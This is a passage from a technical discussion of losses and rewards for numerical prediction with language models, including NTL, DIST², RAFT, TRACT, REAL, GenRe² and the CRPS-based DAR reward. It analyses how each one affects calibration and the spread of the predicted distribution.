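where μ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Digits far from the centre have a larger dⱼ and so receive too little probability. If the true digit is 2, 5 or 8 with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the optimum gives 5 a probability of 0.61 and each of the others just under 0.20. The SD of the digit falls from 2.12 to 1.88.

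NTL-WAS is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual cumulative distributions over the digits. Squaring the differences before summing them would make the loss proper, because it would then be CRPS over digits.

The other main version, NTL-MSE, penalises the squared distance between the correct digit and the mean predicted digit. Zausinger and colleagues consider it weaker, because the penalty is zero if the correct digit is 4 and the model puts half its probability on 0 and half on 8. Yet it remains proper when added to cross-entropy. Its expected value is the variance of the true digit plus the squared gap between the predicted and true means, so the true distribution minimises both parts of the loss. (Used alone, a squared error on the predicted mean, like the one Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025) propose in *Better autoregressive regression with LLMs via regression-aware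 fine-tuning*, would leave the spread unconstrained.)

NTL-WAS raised accuracy on a large set of mathematics questions from 64% to 75%. Each question has one correct answer that follows from the input, so both parts of the loss are lowest when the model puts all its probability on that answer, and the bias does no harm. The method also reduced the RMSE of predictions of how funny readers found a joke from 2.01 to 1.81. That outcome is uncertain, but RMSE cannot show whether a predicted distribution is too narrow.

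Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Metric Distance to Autoregressive Multimodal Foundational Models*, blur the target instead. Their loss, DIST², compares the model's digit probabilities with a distribution that peaks at the correct digit and falls off with distance from it. They add it to cross-entropy with a weight of 0.1. The optimum is then a mixture of 91% of the true distribution and 9% of a blurred copy of it, so DIST² tends to make distributions too wide.

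For example, suppose the correct digit is certain to be 5 and the blurring weights fall off as exp(−d²), where d is the distance from 5. The optimal model gives 5 a probability of 96% and gives 4 and 6 about 1.9% each. If this is the thousands digit of 5,464, the model has a 4% chance of being wrong by roughly 1,000 or more. Chung and colleagues also describe a version that multiplies the loss for the thousands digit by 4 because that digit matters more. This strengthens the blur on the digit where mistakes cause the largest errors, and raises the chance of getting that digit wrong to about 12%.

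Blurring helps most when data are scarce. In a robotic manipulation task, DIST² increased the success rate from 49.6% to 53.9% with 1,000 training examples, but only from 88.5% to 89.5% with 100,000. Ideally the blur would shrink as the model learns the true frequencies from more data, but the fixed weight keeps it constant.

Both methods also measure distance between digits, not between whole numbers. NTL penalises an error of one in the thousands digit as much as an error of one in the units digit. If the label is 40, a first digit of 3 gets the same penalty whether the model goes on to write 39 or 30. Chung and colleagues handle such cases by adding close neighbours like 39 to the training comparison and setting the distance for the tens digit to zero.

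*Beyond Token-level Supervision* tested these losses on 100 tabular datasets and found no consistent gain over cross-entropy. When the point estimate was the mean of 128 samples, average R² was 0.637 with cross-entropy, 0.639 with NTL-WAS and only 0.468 with DIST². When it was the median, average R² was 0.612 with cross-entropy and 0.610 with DIST². Blurring may explain why DIST² did worse only with the mean. The numbers were in binary, where a digit's only neighbour is the opposite digit, so a small probability of a wrong first digit moves some samples by half the range. This shifts the mean much more than the median.

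*DEL* (2026) introduces another distance loss and describes earlier ones as penalties on digits other than the label's. But when the quantity is uncertain, some of those digits should have substantial probability.

### When next-token training gives calibrated answers

No real model reaches the optimum of its loss, so a theory of calibration needs a weaker assumption. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer one for models that answer questions in free text. For each question, they sample 50 answers at temperature 1 and group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong to one class. The most common class is the model's prediction, and its share of the samples is the model's confidence. The model is confidence-calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the questions for which its confidence is 70%.

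Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability to 0.6 and scaling up the other answers to compensate would reduce the expected loss by 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general result that a model is confidence-calibrated if and only if no adjustment of the top answer's probability, based on the confidence alone, would lower its cross-entropy on the test distribution.

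The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. It depends on the assumption that cross-entropy training makes any improvement the model can easily learn. To make the adjustment above, a model must change its probabilities from the first token on, so it needs an estimate of how likely each final answer is before it writes anything. Researchers can test whether a model has this estimate without knowing the correct answers. For several Qwen2.5 models, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of each model's own answers from the question. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the original model tended to be well calibrated.

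The theory leads to three predictions, which were tested in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. The first prediction is that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Nearly all were, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, and more accurate models were not better calibrated.

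The second prediction is that reinforcement learning and similar methods can break calibration, because their objectives are not proper scores. The theory does not predict whether this causes overconfidence or underconfidence, but many of the post-trained models were overconfident. In the clearest comparison, of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version with SFT were better calibrated than one that had also been through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This supports the distinction between proper and improper objectives, although preference optimisation differs from rewarding numerical accuracy.

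The third prediction is that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, can also break calibration. On a hard problem, the model cannot predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. On the easier set, their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples.

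### From answer classes to numbers

The equivalence between calibration and loss applies to any grouping of outputs, so the classes can be ranges of numbers, such as values below 10,000 bytes and values above. If a model's probabilities for these two classes are wrong in a consistent way, a simple adjustment would lower its loss.

The condition that a model can predict its own answers is easier to meet for numbers than for sentences. If the exponent comes first or the length is fixed, the probabilities of the first few tokens give the probability that the answer falls in each of several broad ranges. The success of Piskorz and colleagues' probes suggests that models can also meet this condition with ordinary number strings.

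Confidence calibration is much weaker than calibration of the whole predictive distribution because it concerns only the most likely class. A model could give 5,460 a probability of 30%, be right 30% of the time, and still place the other 70% far too close to 5,460. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect full calibration over a large number of classes, because the necessary adjustments are too varied for a model to learn. Three decimal digits already give 1,000 classes. Training should remove errors with a simple pattern, such as distributions that are all too narrow by the same factor, but it may leave errors that affect only the tails for certain types of input.

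The theory also requires that the test data resemble the training data and that the model be close to its lowest held-out loss. Pretraining usually meets the second condition because developers monitor that loss. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that image classifiers are often overconfident because developers keep training them while the error rate improves, even if the held-out loss is rising. Someone who fine-tunes a regression model for many passes over the data and keeps the version with the best RMSE risks the same overconfidence.

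If the model reasons before it gives a number, differences in the reasoning add to the spread of its answers across repeated runs. The theory gives no reason to expect the resulting distribution of answers to be calibrated, even if training used a proper scoring rule for every token.

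## Why pointwise losses and rewards give the wrong spread

Cross-entropy has the right optimum, even if trained models often miss it. Pointwise objectives do not, because a model can reach the best possible score with a spread that has nothing to do with its uncertainty. For squared error, a short identity explains this. Let p be a number sampled from the model for one input, and let y be the true value. Then

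E(p − y)² = (E p − y)² + Var(p),

where the expectation is over the model's samples. The first term on the right is the squared error of the predictive distribution's mean, and the second is the distribution's variance. In the earlier GRPO example, the target was 50 and the rollouts were 48, 51, 56 and 45. Their mean is exactly 50, so the first term is zero and the average squared error of 16.5 comes entirely from the spread.

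If the outcome also varies, with mean μ and SD σ, the expected squared error is (E p − μ)² + Var(p) + σ². A calibrated model that knows μ has a variance of σ². But σ² is a constant that the model cannot change, so nothing in the objective pushes Var(p) towards it. What happens to the spread depends on which number the objective scores:

| Number scored by squared error | Expected loss | Effect on the spread |
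|---|---|---|
| The single output a of an output head | (a − μ)² + σ² | There is no spread |
| Each sampled number p | (E p − μ)² + Var(p) + σ² | Training shrinks it towards zero |
| The mean of the predictive distribution, E p | (E p − μ)² + σ² | Any spread is equally good |

An output head trained on squared error returns one number per input, so the user has to estimate the uncertainty another way, such as from the head's errors on held-out cases. The other two objectives leave the model with a distribution that looks usable, so their effects are easier to overlook.

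### Rewards for each sampled number

Under any pointwise reward, a model maximises its expected reward by always giving the same answer. Let w(v) be the probability that the model gives to the value v, and let r(v) be the average reward that v earns over the possible outcomes. The expected reward is Σ w(v) r(v), a weighted average of the r(v), so it cannot exceed the largest r(v). The model reaches that maximum by putting all its probability on the value with the highest r(v), and the shape of the reward affects only which value that is.

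The table uses the earlier example, in which the values 10, 20 and 60 have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. It compares a model that always gives the best single answer (the mean, median or mode, depending on the measure) with one that samples from the true distribution.

| Measure | Samples from the true distribution | Always gives the best single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 912 | 456 |
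| Expected absolute error | 21.6 | 16 |
| Chance of an exact match | 34% | 40% |

A model that samples from the true distribution is perfectly calibrated, yet it does worse on every pointwise measure. Its expected squared error is twice that of a model that always predicts the mean, because its own variance adds to the variance of the outcome. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because it depends on the logarithm of w(v), the probability the model gives to the value v, so a model that gives zero probability to a possible outcome has an infinite expected loss.

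Exact-match rewards are common in training on questions with one correct answer, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that they often make calibration worse. With other rewards, the single value that predictions collapse to depends on the scale used to measure error. If 100 and 10,000 are equally likely, answering 5,050 maximises the expected squared-error reward, but the best answer is 1,000 if the error is measured on logarithms.

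Squared error pushes the spread towards zero however good or bad the predictions are. If the predictive distribution is normal with an SD of s, the spread adds s² to the expected squared error. The slope of this penalty is 2s, however far off the mean is. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate therefore shrinks s by the same percentage at every step, so the model can become nearly certain while its mean is still badly wrong.

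Full collapse also stops learning. When all the rollouts for an input give the same number, they get the same reward, so their rewards don't show whether a higher or lower number would be better, even if the number is far from the target.

### The effect of a penalty for leaving the starting model

Many reinforcement learning systems subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the trained model close to the starting one. The penalty is usually the KL divergence between the two models' distributions, multiplied by a coefficient β. Park and colleagues, for example, used such a penalty.

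With w₀(v) for the starting model's probabilities, the objective becomes

Σ w(v) [r(v) − β ln(w(v)/w₀(v))].

Setting the derivative with respect to each w(v) to a common constant, so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the optimum:

w(v) ∝ w₀(v) exp(r(v)/β).

The optimal model therefore multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows with the reward. For squared error, r(v) = −(v − μ)² − σ². The σ² term lowers the reward of every value equally, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 cancels it.

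Suppose the starting distribution is normal with mean m₀ and SD τ. The optimum is then proportional to

exp(−(v − m₀)²/(2τ²) − (v − μ)²/β).

This is another normal distribution, with a variance of

1/(1/τ² + 2/β).

The formula includes the starting spread and the penalty coefficient, but not the noise in the outcome. With τ = 1 and β = 0.1, the variance is 1/21 and the SD is 0.22, so a 90% interval extends 0.36 on either side of the mean. If the mean is right, this interval contains the outcome 28% of the time when the outcome's SD is 1 and 6% of the time when it is 5.

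The starting model may already distinguish noisy inputs from less noisy ones, so that τ differs from input to input. The table shows what happens when the starting model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that for every input its mean is right and τ equals the outcome's SD. β is again 0.1.

| SD of the outcome and of the starting model | SD after training | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
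| 0.1 | 0.09 | 87% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 6% |

Training barely changes the SD for the least noisy input but makes the other two SDs far too small. The largest SD was 50 times the smallest before training and is only about 2.4 times the smallest afterwards. The trained model is therefore too confident overall and has also lost most of the information about which inputs are uncertain.

No single value of β fixes this. The optimal variance is always smaller than τ², so if the starting model is calibrated or too narrow, every finite β makes the spread too small. If the starting model is too wide, the β that gives the correct spread is 2σ²τ²/(τ² − σ²), which depends on the input. With τ = 1, it is 0.67 for an outcome with an SD of 0.5 and 8.5 for one with an SD of 0.9.

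The result also depends on the units. When τ is large, the optimal SD is close to √(β/2), which for β = 0.1 is 0.22 kilobytes if the targets are in kilobytes and 0.22 bytes if they are in bytes. (GRPO removes this dependence by dividing by the SD of the rewards, but that step introduces a distortion of its own.)

With an exact-match reward, the noise does affect the optimum, but the model still becomes overconfident. In the example with outcomes of 10, 20 and 60, the expected reward r(v) is the true probability of v. A model that starts with the true probabilities and trains with β = 0.1 ends up giving 10 a probability of 64%, although 10 is correct 40% of the time.

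### GenRe² on tabular data

*Beyond Token-level Supervision* reports the broadest test of a pointwise reward for numerical prediction. Its method, GenRe², trains a decoder with cross-entropy, then with reinforcement learning. The main experiment uses small decoders trained from scratch on 100 tabular datasets, not large language models. For each input, GenRe² samples 16 complete numbers, each with eight binary digits. Each number's reward is its negative squared error, with the error measured in standard deviations of the training targets. The stated objective does not penalize moving away from the starting model.

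The researchers tried two algorithms, GRPO and ReMax. ReMax subtracts the reward of the greedy output from each rollout's reward and does not divide by the SD. With the median of 128 samples as the point estimate, average RMSE fell from 0.548 with cross-entropy alone to 0.532 with GRPO and 0.519 with ReMax. These figures come from the December 2025 preprint. The ICML 2026 version of GenRe² also includes distillation, which gives the model more detailed feedback on its own outputs.

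About half of the improvement with ReMax was available without reinforcement learning. Taking the mean of the cross-entropy model's samples instead of the median lowered RMSE from 0.548 to 0.533. This is expected, because the mean is the best summary under squared error, and a squared-error reward moves every sample towards it. With the mean used both before and after training, which is the fair comparison, ReMax lowered RMSE from 0.533 to 0.515, or about 3%. The choice of summary also mattered less after training, as one would expect if the samples were closer together.

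The paper also reports narrowing on a dataset about demand for shared bicycles, where the entropy of the output distribution fell by more than half during training. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability over the possible outputs, so lower entropy means more certainty.

The researchers also drew k samples per input, kept only the one closest to the true value, and computed R² from those. The model trained with GenRe² did better with one sample, but the cross-entropy model overtook it as k increased. Selecting samples this way is impossible in practice because it requires the true value, but the result indicates that the cross-entropy model more often gave some probability to values near the truth. An overly wide distribution would also do well on this test, so the result is evidence that training with GenRe² narrowed the distribution, but it doesn't establish that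 the cross-entropy model was calibrated.

The paper's discussion acknowledges that reinforcement learning tends to make the distribution too sharp and harms calibration, but its main results do not include coverage, so they do not show how large the calibration error was.

The researchers kept the version of each model with the best validation reward, but this did not protect against collapse. By the identity at the start of this section, the reward on new inputs also improves when Var(p) falls. Validation reward can show that the means are getting worse, but if the means stay the same, the model with the narrowest predictions always gets the best reward. Held-out cross-entropy would have been a better warning, since it rises when a model becomes confident in wrong values.

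The Wasserstein distance between the samples and the true value also fell on most of the 100 datasets, which the researchers interpret as a better approximation of the target. But this distance is the average absolute error of the samples, so it can fall because the samples are better centred, because their spread has collapsed, or both.

The researchers also applied GenRe² to Akhauri and colleagues' 300-million-parameter model of code performance. The rank correlation rose from 0.935 to 0.967 for memory use and from 0.536 to 0.598 for GPU latency. The reward used squared error after converting each value from bytes or milliseconds into a normal score based on its rank in the training set, so that a few enormous programs would not dominate. A model trained this way collapses towards the mean normal score, which can correspond to a value far from the mean in bytes. This probably helps explain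 why R² for memory was only 0.083 despite the high rank correlation.

### Losses on the predicted mean

Regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT), the method of Lukasik and colleagues, penalises the squared difference between the label and the model's average prediction. For a star rating, this is the average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the model's probability for each. The optimiser adjusts these probabilities directly, without sampling and scoring individual answers.

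The most likely answer can be far from the mean. Averaging over the model's predicted distribution avoids this problem, but the average can still be sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. Lukasik and colleagues prove that on a scale from 0 to 100, a model whose KL divergence from the true distribution is no more than 0.01 can have a mean off by 2.5. Cross-entropy does not specifically target errors in the mean, so they train on the mean itself.

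RAFT's loss constrains only the mean of the model's distribution. Suppose the similarity of two sentences, on a scale from 0 to 5, is certain to be 2.6. RAFT uses only whole digits, so the model has to spread probability over more than one digit to get a mean of 2.6. It can give 2 a probability of 0.4 and 3 a probability of 0.6, for an SD of 0.49, or it can give 1 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4, for an SD of 1.96. Both distributions have a loss of zero, but neither SD matches the actual uncertainty about the answer, which is zero.

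The proof that RAFT can reach the best possible mean relies on this freedom. A mixture of the smallest and largest values can produce any mean between them, so the model does not need a separate token for every target. Because the gradient becomes zero as soon as the mean is right, the spread depends on the starting model and the path of training.

RAFT did improve accuracy. Lukasik and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2 models on 10,000 Amazon reviews per product category. For reviews of wireless products, the two-billion-parameter model had an RMSE of 0.70 with cross-entropy and ordinary decoding, 0.67 with cross-entropy and the predicted mean, and 0.47 with RAFT. An output head trained on squared error reached 0.51, so most of the gain came from the squared-error loss rather than from keeping digit tokens as the output. RAFT's advantage over the head depended on pretraining, since the head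 did much better when both started from random weights (0.94 against 1.85 for RAFT).

*TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) extended the approach to models that grade text from 1 to 5 and explain their reasoning before giving a score. One copy of the model first trains on examples of reasoning written by GPT-4. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on reasoning generated by the first, paired with the correct scores. With Mistral-7B, TRACT's scores had an average correlation of 0.650 with the reference scores on four benchmarks, compared with 0.623 for RAFT without reasoning and 0.557 for ordinary fine-tuning with reasoning.

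Much of this gain, too, comes from using the mean. When Chiang and colleagues kept the self-generated reasoning but trained with cross-entropy alone, the correlation was 0.521 with ordinary decoding and 0.617 with the probability-weighted mean of the scores. Adding the squared-error loss raised it by another 0.033, to 0.650.

TRACT's loss also includes cross-entropy on the score. Adding this term makes the total loss a proper scoring rule for the distribution of scores that follows a given piece of reasoning, just as adding cross-entropy to the NTL-MSE penalty on the mean digit makes that sum proper.

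Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, added reinforcement learning. For each text, the model writes several chains of reasoning. The reward for a chain is the log probability of the correct score minus the squared error of the mean score that follows the chain. Training makes the better-rewarded chains more likely and adjusts the score probabilities directly.

Starting from a TRACT model based on Mistral-7B, REAL raised the average correlation from 0.632 to 0.679. An exact-match reward reached only 0.641, and a reward based on the squared error of the most likely score reached 0.634. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the information lost by decoding a single score. If the correct score is 5, two chains that lead to a 5 get the same reward under either simpler scheme, even if one gives 5 a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.8. REAL can distinguish them because the means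 of their score distributions differ. With Qwen3-32B, the correlation rose from 0.626 for a RAFT model to 0.710 with REAL.

The effect of REAL on the spread has two parts. If c is a chain of reasoning and m(c) is the mean score that follows it, the identity becomes

E(m(c) − y)² = (E m(c) − y)² + Var(m(c)),

with the expectation taken over the chains. The squared-error part of the reward therefore penalises disagreement between chains but ignores the spread of scores after each chain. The log-probability part fills this gap. It is highest on average when every chain leads to the true distribution, in which case all the chains have the same mean and there is no disagreement to penalise. The full objective thus has a calibrated optimum, whereas the squared-error part alone does not.

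At least in this case, including the log probability constrained the whole distribution without making the predicted mean less accurate. The correlation rose from 0.660 to 0.679, and the RMSE fell from 1.03 to 0.97.

Another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments gives a rough estimate of how much the chains disagree. Averaging the predictions from ten chains instead of one lowered RMSE only from 0.968 to 0.964. If the chains are independent, averaging ten removes nine-tenths of Var(m(c)) from the squared error, so the variance is about (0.968² − 0.964²)/0.9 = 0.0086, or an SD of 0.09 points. Someone who ran the model repeatedly and used the variation in its mean scores as the uncertainty would expect errors about a tenth of their real size. The score distribution after each chain may be much wider, so this does not establish that the model's full distribution is overconfident.

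The main results for RAFT, TRACT and REAL consist of RMSE, mean absolute error and correlations, with no coverage or other measure of calibration. Zhang and colleagues prove that the mean of the true distribution maximises the Pearson correlation as well as minimising squared error. That justifies training on the mean for these benchmarks, but it gives no reason to trust the spread of the predicted distribution.

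### When collapse is harmless

One argument for pointwise rewards is that many users want only a point estimate. If they measure error in the same way as the reward, a collapsed model is ideal. A single sample from a calibrated model that knows μ has an expected squared error of 2σ², and averaging 64 samples reduces this to 1.016σ². A model that has collapsed to μ achieves σ² with one sample. A service that makes millions of predictions a day would therefore need much less computation with the collapsed model, though its predictions would be barely more accurate than the averages.

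The reply fails if the user's loss function differs from the one used in the reward. Suppose a scheduler has to reserve memory for a program, and the program crashes if the reservation is too small. The scheduler needs a high percentile of the possible memory use, such as the 95th. A model that has collapsed to the mean gives no information about that percentile, however many times the scheduler samples it. If the developer instead rewarded each rollout with the negative pinball loss for the 95th percentile, the model would collapse to the number the scheduler needs. But the developer would have to know the required percentile before training, and a user with a different loss function would need another model.

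A second defence is that the target may be deterministic, like peak memory in Akhauri and colleagues' data. On this view, a squared-error reward and a proper scoring rule have the same optimum, a spike at the true value, and a good model should collapse to it.

This is true of a model that can work out the answer, but not of one that can't. If three programs use 9,000, 10,000 and 11,000 bytes and a model cannot tell them apart, the differences between them affect training exactly as noise would. The best distribution under cross-entropy gives each value a probability of one third, while the best under a squared-error reward puts all the probability on 10,000, which is wrong for two of the three programs.

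| Model's distribution for all three programs | Average squared error of a sample | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One third each on 9,000, 10,000 and 11,000 | 1,333,333 | 1.10 |
| All on 10,000 | 666,667 | infinite |

The overconfident model ranks first under the squared-error reward and last under cross-entropy, even though every individual target is deterministic. The two objectives agree only when the model can identify each program and predict its memory use exactly.

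Experiments on real programs fit this account. The collapsed model in Park and colleagues' memory task was trained with a squared-error reward on noise-free targets, and its errors were still many orders of magnitude larger than its spread. Even after the same recalibration, the 90% intervals of models trained with that reward missed the intended coverage by an average of 42 percentage points across five datasets, compared with 15 for SFT.

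Someone who wants both the accuracy of a pointwise reward and an uncertainty estimate can take the point estimate from the model trained with reinforcement learning and the spread from the model as it was before that training. This means running two models instead of one, and the spread describes the uncertainty of the earlier model, which may have been wrong about different inputs. The spread will also be too narrow if fine-tuning made the earlier model overconfident, so the combination still needs to be checked on held-out cases.

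## Rewarding a set of samples as one distribution

A pointwise reward makes the spread collapse because each rollout's reward depends only on its own distance from the target. Scoring all the rollouts for an input together makes the reward also depend on how they are spread. *Distribution-Aware Reward* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) does this with CRPS, whose expected value is best when the predicted distribution matches the true one. The paper compares its method, DAR, with SFT and with the squared-error reward that produced the collapsed memory model.

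### How DAR credits each rollout

For each input, the software samples K rollouts and extracts a number from each. It assigns each number a probability of 1/K and computes the CRPS of the resulting distribution with the usual estimator. The set's score, S, is the negative of the CRPS, so a higher score is better.

GRPO needs a separate reward for each rollout. If every rollout received S, subtracting the group's mean reward would leave zero for all of them. DAR therefore removes rollout k, computes the score S₋ₖ of the remaining K − 1 rollouts, and gives rollout k the difference:

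Rₖ = S − S₋ₖ.

This leave-one-out credit is positive if removing the rollout makes the set worse. With samples 3, 4 and 8 and a target of 5, the full set has a CRPS of 0.89.

| Rollout | CRPS of the other two | DAR credit | Squared-error reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.11 | −4 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.36 | −1 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.36 | −9 |

Squared error gives the rollout 8 the lowest reward. DAR gives it the same credit as 4 because it is the only rollout above the target of 5, even though it is three times as far from the target as 4 is. After GRPO's normalisation, the squared-error rewards for 3, 4 and 8 are 0.20, 1.11 and −1.31, so the optimiser makes 8 less likely. The normalised DAR credits are −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71, so the optimiser makes 3 less likely and both 4 and 8 more likely.

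GRPO compares rollouts only within a group, so only the differences between credits matter. Apart from a constant shared by the whole group, the credit of a rollout works out as

(average distance to the other rollouts − distance to the target)/(K − 1).

For 3, 4 and 8, this gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, each 0.39 more than the credit in the table. A rollout therefore scores well if it is close to the target and far from the other rollouts. A pointwise reward has no term for the distance from the other rollouts.

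Suppose the target is 5 and eleven of twelve rollouts give 4. If the last one gives 6, its average distance to the others is 2 and its distance to the target is 1, a difference of 1. For each of the eleven, the difference is 2/11 − 1 = −0.82. Squared error would give all twelve the same reward, but DAR gives the lone rollout a higher one, and would still do so if its value were anything between 6 and 26. DAR thus widens the distribution when the rollouts cluster in the wrong place. If the eleven had been exactly right, any rollout away from them would have received a lower reward than they did, which narrows the distribution.

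### Effects on accuracy

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with four billion parameters, using K = 12 rollouts per input at a temperature of 1. Training took up to 300 steps of 256 inputs each. The SFT and squared-error versions used the same batch size and number of steps. Each run took one to two days on four H100 processors. DAR added almost no computation to ordinary GRPO because the extra arithmetic involves only 12 numbers per input.

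Two of the datasets come from Akhauri and colleagues' work. KBSS contains the latency of GPU kernels, and APPS contains the peak memory of Python programs. Each had 6,000 training and 1,000 test examples. The other three datasets concern molecules, which the model receives as text strings such as CCO for ethanol. ESOL contains their solubility in water, FreeSolv gives the energy change when they move from gas into water, and Lipophilicity measures how readily they dissolve in fat rather than water. The point estimate was always the mean of 32 samples.

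| Dataset | Measure | SFT | Squared-error reward | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBSS | Rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| APPS | Rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| ESOL | RMSE (lower is better) | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.871 |
| FreeSolv | RMSE (lower is better) | 2.755 | 2.561 | 2.360 |
| Lipophilicity | RMSE (lower is better) | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.776 |

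DAR was the most accurate on all five, and the difference was statistically significant on all but ESOL. Specialised chemistry models are still more accurate. Uni-Mol, which uses the three-dimensional structure of each molecule, had a lower RMSE than DAR on all three molecule datasets, including 1.480 on FreeSolv.

One possible reason that rewarding the spread improves the mean is that DAR keeps the rollouts different from one another, so their rewards continue to indicate which direction is better. On KBSS, the entropy of the model's output stayed higher during training with DAR than with the squared-error reward. Park and colleagues argue instead that compressed predictions make it harder to rank examples correctly. This seems less likely because a model with no spread for any single input can still rank inputs well, as the collapsed memory model did.

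The ablations partly support this explanation. Adding a variance bonus to the squared-error reward lowered RMSE on FreeSolv from 2.561 to 2.388, close to DAR's 2.360, but did not improve the rank correlation on KBSS (0.59). Replacing CRPS with a log score while keeping leave-one-out credit gave 2.368 on FreeSolv and 0.63 on KBSS. Keeping CRPS but replacing leave-one-out credit with a group-mean version gave 2.374 and 0.62. DAR beat every alternative on every dataset, though often by a small margin.

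These comparisons cover only accuracy, so they do not show which reward gives the best spread. In theory, bonuses for diversity should give a poor spread. If V is the variance of the model's distribution, the expected squared error includes V, and a bonus of λV changes this term to (1 − λ)V. The spread then collapses if λ is below 1 and grows without limit if λ is above 1. With a bonus of λ times the SD, the optimal SD is λ/2 for every input, however uncertain the model is. With a bonus of λ times the entropy, the optimal SD for a normal distribution is √(λ/2), again for every input.

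CRPS avoids this because its penalty for a wider distribution depends on the errors. When the rollouts closely straddle the target, the penalty for moving them farther from it outweighs the reward for extra spread. When they all miss by a wide margin on the same side, moving half of them up and half down by the same amount leaves their average distance to the target unchanged, and CRPS rewards the added distance between them.

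### A task with a known distribution

Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model, with half a billion parameters, on synthetic data. The input is a single number x, and the outcome comes from one of two normal distributions whose centres, SD and relative probability depend on x. At x = 0, the two are equally likely, with centres at 0 and −1.2 and an SD of 0.19 each. The optimum under a squared-error reward is to predict −0.6, which is more than three SDs from either centre, where outcomes almost never occur. Under a CRPS reward, the optimum is a distribution with both peaks.

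The model learned from 1,200 examples with x between −6 and 6, and the test also covered values from −10 to 10. According to the project page for *Distribution-Aware Reward*, DAR's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the outcomes, the highest of the language-model methods. An ensemble of small neural networks that output normal distributions had a lower RMSE than DAR.

This is the only one of the six tasks where the true distribution is known for every input, so it could directly test whether DAR learns the right spread. Park and colleagues plotted the predicted mean with a band of one SD on either side, but the metrics they report for this task, RMSE and rank correlation, don't depend on the spread.

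### Calibration before and after rescaling

Park and colleagues' main evidence on calibration is the coverage of 90% intervals. After a recalibration step that rescales the predicted variances, coverage differed from 90% by an average of 3 percentage points for DAR, 15 for SFT and 42 for the squared-error reward across the five real datasets. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so intervals that are too wide can be off by at most 10 points. The averages for SFT and the squared-error reward therefore mean that their intervals were still too narrow on at least some datasets after rescaling.

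Rescaling corrects SDs that are all too large or too small by the same factor, so the result suggests that DAR's SDs are roughly proportional to its errors. To indicate how large that factor is, the next table shows each model's average SD divided by its typical error, using the paper's figures for the raw samples. For a calibrated normal distribution with the same SD for every input, the ratio would be 1.25 if the error is measured by mean absolute error (MAE) and 1 if it is measured by RMSE.

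| Dataset | Error measure | SFT | Squared-error reward | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBSS | MAE | 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| APPS | MAE | 0.07 | below 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| ESOL | RMSE | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| FreeSolv | RMSE | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Lipophilicity | RMSE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

On the molecule datasets ESOL, FreeSolv and Lipophilicity, DAR's average SDs were 0.255, 0.311 and 0.128, against RMSEs of 0.871, 2.360 and 0.776. The SDs were therefore three to eight times too small. If the errors were normal and every input had the average SD, the raw 90% intervals would contain the true value 37%, 17% and 21% of the time, respectively.

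DAR's ratio was far better than that of the squared-error reward on Lipophilicity, KBSS and APPS, but SFT's was better still. SFT's spread was about right on average on KBSS and much too narrow on the other four datasets, which does not fit Park and colleagues' description of its uncertainty as overly diffuse.

An average SD is not strictly comparable with an RMSE, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Suppose a tenth of the molecules have an SD of 3 and the rest have an SD of 0.1. A perfectly calibrated model would then have an average SD of 0.39 and an RMSE of 0.95, so its spread would look 2.4 times too small. The problem is probably worse for APPS, where a few enormous programs can dominate the error. But this effect could explain a factor of six or eight only if the SDs varied even more than in the example. Comparing the root mean square SD with the RMSE, within groups of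 similar predicted SD, would show whether the spread is really too small.

The bracket rate, which Park and colleagues tracked during training on KBSS, does not have this weakness. It is the share of inputs for which at least one rollout is at or below the target and at least one is at or above it. The rate reached 53.6% with DAR and was lower with the squared-error reward. For a calibrated model, the target is equally likely to take any of the 13 positions among 12 rollouts. Two of these positions are outside the rollouts' range, so the bracket rate should be 11/13, or 85%. DAR's rollouts therefore missed the target about three times as often as they should have.

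On APPS, DAR's CRPS and MAE were both 2.3% lower than those of the squared-error reward, so its better CRPS reflects more accurate centres. On KBSS, SFT's CRPS was 25% lower than that of the squared-error reward, even though its MAE was slightly higher (0.013 milliseconds against 0.012), so the improvement must come from the spread of its distributions. DAR had the lowest MAE of the three, 0.011 milliseconds, but its narrow distributions gave it a worse CRPS than SFT.

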